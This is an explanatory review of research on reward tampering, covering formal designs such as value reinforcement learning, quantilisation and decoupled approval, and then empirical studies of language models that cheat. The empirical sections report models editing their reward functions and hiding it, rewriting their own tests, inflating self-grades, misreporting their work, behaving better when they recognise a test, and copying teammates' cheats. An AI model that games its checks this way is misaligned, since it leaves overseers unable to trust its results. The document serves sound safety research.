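Suppose a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1, the evidence will rule out the utility function under which losing is bad. The agent foresees that it will then believe it did well, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

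Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the actions that the agent may choose. The agent makes two predictions about each state s:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r, including any effect of tampering.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the state is really worth r, which is the total probability of the candidates that give it that value.

The rule permits an action only if

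B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state that the action could lead to. A rigged sensor reports 1 with certainty, so B(1 | s) = 1, but in the lost position C(1 | s) is only 1/3. The rule therefore forbids the plan. The designer doesn't have to list the possible forms of tampering or find out where the agent's model represents the condition of its sensors.

The proof that this removes the incentive is short. The agent values an action a by adding up

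B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

over all states, rewards and utility functions. Bayes' rule gives

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

For any permitted action, B(r | s) cancels the C(r | s) in the denominator. This leaves C(u) · C(r | s, u), and adding it up over all possible rewards gives C(u), because the probabilities C(r | s, u) add up to 1. The value of the action is therefore the sum, over states and utility functions, of

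B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the expression. The agent values each state by what it currently believes about u, and can't raise that value by planning to receive more favorable evidence. In the chess example, losing is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

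The researchers tested the rule in the 20-state world where the reward-maximising agent always chose the filter that returned 3. The new agent had ten candidate utility functions and worked out their probabilities to high precision from two well-chosen states that the researchers knew were undistorted. Under most settings, the rule then permitted only states with the filter that leaves rewards unchanged. However, the agent made only one choice, and its model described exactly what each filter did.

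The exact equality would be hard to satisfy outside a toy world. It must hold in every state an action could lead to, however unlikely, and almost any action carries some small chance of a broken sensor. Applied strictly, the rule could leave a robot with no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much protection an approximate version would give.

The proof also doesn't rule out a utility function that values the sensor reading itself. Every reading is consistent with such a function, whether or not the agent has tampered. Everitt and Hutter suggest that these functions may initially have too little probability to matter. Cohen's proximal model is essentially the same hypothesis, and he expects an advanced agent to take it seriously.

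### When false rewards look like real ones

Value reinforcement learning needs a model that can predict which actions distort the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can do without such a model. Their corrupt-reward decision process, a simpler forerunner of REALab's model, includes a corruption function that turns the true reward of each state into the observed reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

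An agent's performance can be measured by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best it could have earned if it had known the world from the start. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can keep its regret low in every world. Every world has a mirror image in which a state worth x is worth 1 − x instead, but the corruption differs so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both.

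Suppose that over t steps the best possible behaviour in a world earns M, the worst earns m, and the agent earns G. In the mirror world, the best behaviour earns t − m and the agent earns t − G. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in the original world and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible behaviour, so in at least one of the two worlds the agent's regret is at least half that. The robot may suspect that the shower reward is false, but if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reward might be the false one.

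Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. A reward-maximiser can still settle in a corrupt state. An agent that treats reward as evidence can too, because it comes to prefer whichever reading seems the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce that reading. With 100 states at risk of corruption, both agents can end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 in true reward at every step.

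### Checking one reward against another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a robot's reward sensor gives a false reading in the shower, the robot therefore has no other evidence to check it against. The problem becomes solvable if the robot can also learn about the shower's reward while it is elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen.

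Suppose at most q states corrupt the information the agent receives while in them. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can get information about each state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are false, so the majority is always right. If up to three states may be corrupt, for example, seven reports are enough. When either condition holds, the agent's average regret per step falls towards zero.

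Careful human evaluations could meet this condition if the agent receives them back in the lab, where its designers can protect the channel. Stories could meet it too, because people can tell a story about any situation from almost anywhere. An agent that learns from stories might find a place where it hears only praise of itself, but stories from other places would outweigh that praise. Watching a person act is a borderline case, since a person's actions mostly reveal the value of situations that person can easily reach.

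The majority vote works because the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. But if a person is wrong about showers in every room, or the agent has deceived that person, all seven reports can be wrong.

### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent with no information beyond its reward should stop trying to maximise that reward. They use quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor (2016), in which the agent picks at random from its high-scoring options. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

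Suppose that q of N states are corrupt, and that high rewards are common enough for at least (1 − δ)N states to pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most q / ((1 − δ)N), and any other state on the list is really worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N))

This guarantee is highest at δ = 1 − √(q/N), where it equals (1 − √(q/N))². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent can expect a true reward of at least 0.94 per step. A reward-maximiser could get almost no true reward under the same conditions.

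This approach also weakens the incentive to pursue a giant reward. If an agent quantilised over plans, a plan with a small chance of a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would be one of many acceptable plans, and the agent would be no more likely to choose it than a plan that barely passed the threshold.

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version with AIXIjs, the program behind the blue tile demo, on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. A single corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and empty tiles gave 0.1. These are the average true rewards per step after a million steps, over 100 runs:

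| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The Q-learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated returns, helped only slightly. Choosing actions at random offers little protection if many of them lead to the same corrupt state, so the quantiliser picks a destination at random instead. It did far better with two or four goal tiles, but its results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and sticks to it.

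The results with one goal tile are puzzling. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and include both the goal and the corrupt tile, so the simple rule should pick each about half the time and average about 0.45. Instead, the reported averages fall from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rises. Something in the implementation, perhaps the way the agent estimated rewards, must have favoured the corrupt tile. The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to this grid anyway, because most of its tiles have low rewards.

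A quantiliser will still tamper if it draws a tampering option, and one such draw could do irreversible harm. Its safety therefore depends on tampering being rare among the high-scoring options. Everitt and colleagues think this plausible, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. But a more capable agent might find many such sequences. Also, if fake rewards are far higher than honest ones, a threshold set too high would exclude all the honest options.

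The simple agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, including any where it could do serious damage. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version for tasks where the agent can't stay in one rewarding state, but they call it unsuitable for practical use. This version has to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues change how a learning agent collects feedback. They start from REALab's value-advice learner and call a supervisor's score for an action "approval". Ordinarily the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken, so an action that disturbs the blocks can inflate its own score.

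In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for a score on the other. This has a similar effect to having a person rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out, so the action can't influence its own rating, but the agent doesn't have to wait for the rating before acting.

Suppose collecting an apple deserves a score of 1 and grabbing a block deserves 0, but grabbing the block adds 10 to the next reading. The agent currently takes each action half the time.

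| Action | Score when the agent asks about the action it took | Average score when it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Collect an apple | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Grab a block | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Ordinary feedback scores the block 9 higher than the apple, while decoupled feedback scores the apple 1 higher, which is the correct margin. Whichever action the agent asks about, it has a 50% chance of grabbing the block at that moment, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores.

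The same thing happens in the policy-gradient update. Let k be the action that the agent asks about and c the amount that the action it takes adds to the reading. The update is

Δθ = α (score(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)

Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the average contribution of tampering is α times the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k). The last average is always zero because it equals the sum of ∇π(k) over all actions, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel out. On average, the agent therefore learns what it would have learned from undistorted scores.

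This holds for any size of c, but only on average. If grabbing the block added four billion instead of 10, every grab would produce an enormous push towards or away from the action the agent had asked about. The pushes would cancel out over many updates, but the first could ruin a neural network. A cap on the score would limit the damage, so an engineer might well want to combine it with this design.

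Value learners need an additional correction because a learner that currently prefers the block will both grab it and ask about it more often. During training, questions about the block then tend to coincide with inflated scores, even though the two draws at each step are independent. Uesato and colleagues compensate by making smaller updates for actions that the agent is more likely to ask about. They ran each version 100 times in a two-state world with the same numbers as the apple example. The agent's estimates favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the corrected learner, 15 with the uncorrected one, and none with a learner using ordinary approval.

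### Decoupled approval in REALab

In the locked-door task, decoupling reduced tampering for both kinds of learner:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with true rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Policy gradient, ordinary approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning, ordinary approval | 26% | 9.5 |
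| Q-learning, decoupled without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Q-learning, decoupled with the correction | 12% | 11.9 |

The agent that learned from ordinary rewards tampered in 78% of episodes, so most of the reduction in tampering came from scoring single actions. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. For the policy-gradient learner, the small rise in true return is within the normal variation between runs, but the fall in tampering is much larger than that variation.

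The supervisor in these runs did not try to discourage tampering, which makes the result more useful because a real supervisor might not recognise tampering. Decoupling mattered more in the 1,000 small abstract worlds. The decoupled policy-gradient learner reached at least 80% of its adviser's true return in all of them, compared with 35% for the ordinary version.

The proof assumes that tampering raises the score of every action equally. Uesato and colleagues note that this fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise their own score in particular. For example, an assistant that flatters its user may leave the user more inclined to approve of flattery. They suspect that decoupling could still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions, because it would then seldom take one and ask about it at the same step. An agent that already flatters often would get less protection. Decoupling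 worked in REALab, even though REALab doesn't meet the assumption exactly either.

Decoupled approval also demands a lot from the supervisor, who has to judge the long-term merit of actions, including ones whose results nobody will see. In REALab, a network scored about 100 million actions, which is more than people could rate. A designer who had the true rewards needed to train such a network would have less need for decoupled approval.

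None of the four papers tested its design on a large language model. The agents in *MONA* also learned from approval, but they received scores for the actions they took. For a language model that writes and runs code, decoupled approval would mean running one answer and grading another. The grader would have to judge the second answer by reading it, because the code could tamper with its own grade if it were run during grading.

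## Have language models tampered with their own rewards?

Language models have tampered with their rewards, mostly in experiments where researchers gave them the means to do so. In one 2026 experiment, a small model that could edit the tests used to grade it ended up doing so almost every time. None of these cases involved a huge reward, because the most a model could gain was a top mark that honest work could also have earned. Newer commercial models also cheat on tests, but much of that cheating exploits weak tests without tampering with the scoring.

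### From flattery to an editable reward

Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the first such test, described in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded worse and worse forms of cheating. In the earliest task, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. In the final task, the researchers gave the model a version of its own code and let it edit the part that set its reward. They never trained it on this task, so any tampering had to carry over from what it had learned earlier.

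The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the evidence in seven of them. A control model that Anthropic trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Adding training that rewarded the model for being helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it not to flatter users reduced tampering much more and also made it hide the tampering less often, but it still tampered more than the control model, which never did.

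In these 45 trials the model changed the reward function itself, so this was tampering in the strict sense. The model gained nothing from the edits, because no training followed. In Anthropic's example, the model makes the function always return 100, which is a perfect score on an ordinary scale and far below Holtman's 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The researchers made tampering more likely than it would normally be by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a private scratchpad for its plans. Anthropic made no claim about how the commercial models of the time would behave in realistic conditions. The experiment still bears on the dispute over learning agents, because no training update had reinforced editing a reward function. A model that knows what a reward function is can extend a general habit of cheating to editing one, even if it has never done so before.

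### How good is the evidence?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI systems. For each study, three reviewers independently judged whether it measured what it set out to measure, covered all of that behaviour, and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence "speculative" if the study failed on any of these criteria, and "weakly plausible" if it found the behaviour and mostly earned a middling mark, called "caution".

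Uuk and colleagues' review rated reward hacking as weakly plausible, based on two studies. The rating reflects the strength of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. The review describes evidence that models went from simple gaming to direct reward tampering and that standard remedies did not remove it, which closely matches Anthropic's experiment. The reviewers objected that the behaviour was rare and that nobody had confirmed it would emerge under natural conditions. They looked only at systems available up to mid-2025, which they acknowledge were already a generation old.

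Anthropic has since trained a model under more natural conditions. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a model of the same class as Anthropic's large Opus models, trained on many production environments vulnerable to reward hacks. The researchers consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent cheating. The model learned to cheat in training, and this generalised to more serious misbehaviour. The result answers part of the reviewers' objection, because nobody had to design a series of increasingly dishonest tasks. However, the researchers knew that the environments were exploitable, and the result concerns reward hacking in general, of which tampering is only one form.

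### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly ask language models to evaluate their own answers, which raises the question of what happens when the evaluation is also the reward. Africa and Ting first worked out when controlling the reward beats honest work for certain. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and three conditions:

- Some action always produces an observed reward of 1.
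- Honest actions earn at most r on average, where r is less than 1.
- The first action remains available in every state.

An agent that manipulates its reward at every step gets 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best, it gets at most

r + γ / (1 − γ)

Since 1 / (1 − γ) equals 1 + γ / (1 − γ), the total reward from manipulation is higher by at least 1 − r. With r = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, manipulation yields 100 and the alternative yields at most 99.9. The margin is small, but an exact planner would still choose manipulation.

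The first condition assumes that manipulation always works, which removes the gamble that Holtman worries about. If manipulation could fail, the success threshold for capped rewards would apply, and an agent that did its job well would need a reliable way to manipulate. The third condition rules out operators who notice the manipulation and stop it.

A model that sets its own reward by grading itself meets all three conditions unless its work is perfect. To test whether real models would exploit this, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small open models, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored each summary by how much wording it shared with a reference summary.

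Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three setups. In the first, the reward was the true score and the model gave no grade. In the second, the model graded its answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third setups used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

On summaries, the Llama model's reward climbed to about 0.95 when it graded itself, while its true score stayed at about 0.05. When the true score was the reward, it was about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. Even the 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because a good summary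 worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, which makes an honest grade look inflated. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative when it did not.

Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up, but correct sums earned no reward here. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and the training didn't remove that ability.

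These models controlled their reward channel, so their behaviour counts as wireheading by Africa and Ting's definition. They didn't have to break into anything, because the researchers had given them that control. A grade could never exceed 1, so no large reward was available. Taking the grade out of the reward removed most of the problem for these two models, but Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model might still inflate its grades, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

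### A text version of the tomato garden

Çağatan and Zhao gave language models a text version of Leike and colleagues' tomato garden, where stepping on the bucket's tile makes every tomato look watered. The prompt told the models which symbol they were and which actions they could take, but did not mention tomatoes, watering or rewards. Each of four models played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, with these average results:

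| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An observed reward above the hidden score means tomatoes looked watered when they were dry. Three of the four models therefore corrupted their inputs to some extent, and the fourth watered the most plants. It is unclear whether the three did so deliberately, because they had no information about what earned reward and may have stepped on the bucket's tile while exploring. In another grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high safety score by accident when it misidentified a tile that could switch it off as an item to collect and walked into it.

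Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO, the algorithm that compares answers within a group. The tomato garden was not among the four grids they used, so these runs show how models respond to a badly designed reward but provide little evidence about tampering. One grid contains a shortcut over a forbidden tile, and an agent that takes it loses points only when a supervisor is present. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In a boat race that rewards crossing arrows in the right direction, the two larger models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward ended at about 22 and their hidden score near 0. None of the models had shown such gaps before training.

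The trained models had no real incentive to cheat in the boat race, because they could have earned about as much by racing properly. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed proper laps without any training on the task, had an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. But the trained models found the back-and-forth trick at once and never tried a whole lap.

Several remedies failed:

| Change | Result |
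|---|---|
| Giving credit for single steps as well as whole episodes | The models settled on the same behaviour |
| Prompting the model to explore | It took the shortcut later, but still took it |
| Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of 2 | No improvement |
| A small bonus for unpredictable behaviour | No improvement on the grids where models cheated |
| A bonus ten times larger | The models' output became incoherent |

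When Çağatan and Zhao told the untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22. Part of what looks like cheating in these grids is therefore ignorance of the task, though the Thinking version scored more than twice as high with no instructions.

### Rewriting the tests

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports the clearest case of tampering during training. The researchers trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to solve programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it also passed every test. To simulate a permissions error, the researchers gave the models write access to the function that ran the tests, but never prompted them to use it.

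Both models went through the same three phases in each of five repeated runs. They tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their own programs failed the new tests. After about ten steps, they mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that could not fail, and this soon became the dominant behavior for the rest of training.

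Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because honest solutions so rarely earned a reward. They first tested this on easier problems. Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. They then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models began to tamper successfully. Wu and Tang also trained with GRPO, which reinforces a success most strongly when the other attempts in its group fail.

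The maximum reward was 3.5 points whether the model tampered or solved the problem honestly. A planner would therefore have compared the chance of solving the problem with the chance of a successful rewrite. Phi solved only about 15% of the test problems even after training without write access, so a rewrite that worked one time in five would have been the better choice.

To find a remedy, Wu and Tang studied the models' internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut, and used 60 of the pairs to calculate the average difference in activity, a "shortcut direction". They scored each answer by projecting its activity onto this direction, and the scores separated tampering from other answers very well. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked tampering much less closely.

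Their preferred remedy, Advantage Modification, uses this score to change the reward before the group comparison. For an answer whose score is z standard deviations above its group's average, the reward becomes

r′ = r (1 − α σ(z))

where σ(z) is a function that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z grows. Answers at or below the average keep their full reward. (As written, the paper takes the score at the end of the prompt, which every answer in a group shares. Presumably it means the end of the answer.)

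Wu and Tang call this a discount, but its effect depends on α. With α = 1, a tampering answer keeps up to half of its 3.5 points, more than the 0.5 points an honest program gets if it compiles but fails. With α = 2, the bracket is negative, so the model loses points for tampering. Phi's tampering rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and larger values brought little further improvement.

After training, the researchers measured how often each model rewrote the tests when it could, and how many problems it solved when it could not:

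| Training | Phi: tampering | Phi: problems solved | Llama: tampering | Llama: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction blocked while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

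The last row is the best argument against relying on any of these remedies. Models that never had write access in training rarely used it when they got it later, and they solved the most problems. Wu and Tang point out that restricting permissions is generally simpler, and they present the open evaluator as a way to study tampering. Advantage Modification would matter more where designers can't restrict them. The AI judge did almost as well with a general instruction to look for attempts to exploit the evaluator, so a company could get much of the benefit without examining its model's internal activity.

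### Cheating that leaves the reward alone

Stronger models often cheat without tampering. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and all but one of the models cheated. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The models looked for published solutions or found answers in the evaluation's files. The scoring worked as designed and the answers were correct, but the test gave the same credit for looking up an answer as for solving the problem.

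Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and some of the instructions made four models cheat more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks also cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

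Other tests mix tampering with milder cheating. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tasks in which they can skip checks, infer answers from nearby data, or tamper with functions that affect the evaluation. Exploit rates across 13 frontier models ranged from 0% to 13.9%, but these rates cover all exploits, so they don't show how many models tampered with the scoring.

A ceiling on the score can make cheating harder to find. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluator METR describes searching for cheating in runs by OpenAI's o3. In one set of research tasks, staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. In another set, no score could exceed 1, so a cheat looked like any other success, and METR had a second model read the outputs and report anything suspicious.

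When METR's staff read every run in three groups of the research tasks, they found many more cases, because many attempts had failed. So some real models try to cheat in ways that don't work. This doesn't show that they are taking Holtman's gamble, since an agent can expect to succeed but fail for lack of skill, and METR attributes none of these attempts to the size of a possible reward.

OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its agents retrieved private grading code and changed evaluation settings. Because changing those settings interferes with the system that scores the agent, this is the closest case to reward tampering outside a deliberate test for it.

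### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, several outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of every variant.

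| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, still well below the 14.1% for the older Opus 5. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

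A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it doesn't involve a reward channel. The headline cheating rates are therefore an upper limit on the rate of tampering in these scenarios, and the true rate could be much lower.

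A low rate can also mean that a model recognises tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment on a task where Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. We would expect this pattern from a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, a habit Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, but a model could also behave better under observation for other reasons.

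The results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but on the unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Some of Fable's cheating was easy to miss because it misreported the numbers its code used, so a grader that relied on its account would have passed the work.

Most of these tests also involve a single agent, and agents that share their work behave differently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents, in which an agent could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work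 to copy, 70% of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Like most of the cheating by commercial models, this exploited a weak check without altering it. But if one agent in a large team found a way to alter the check, the others might copy it.
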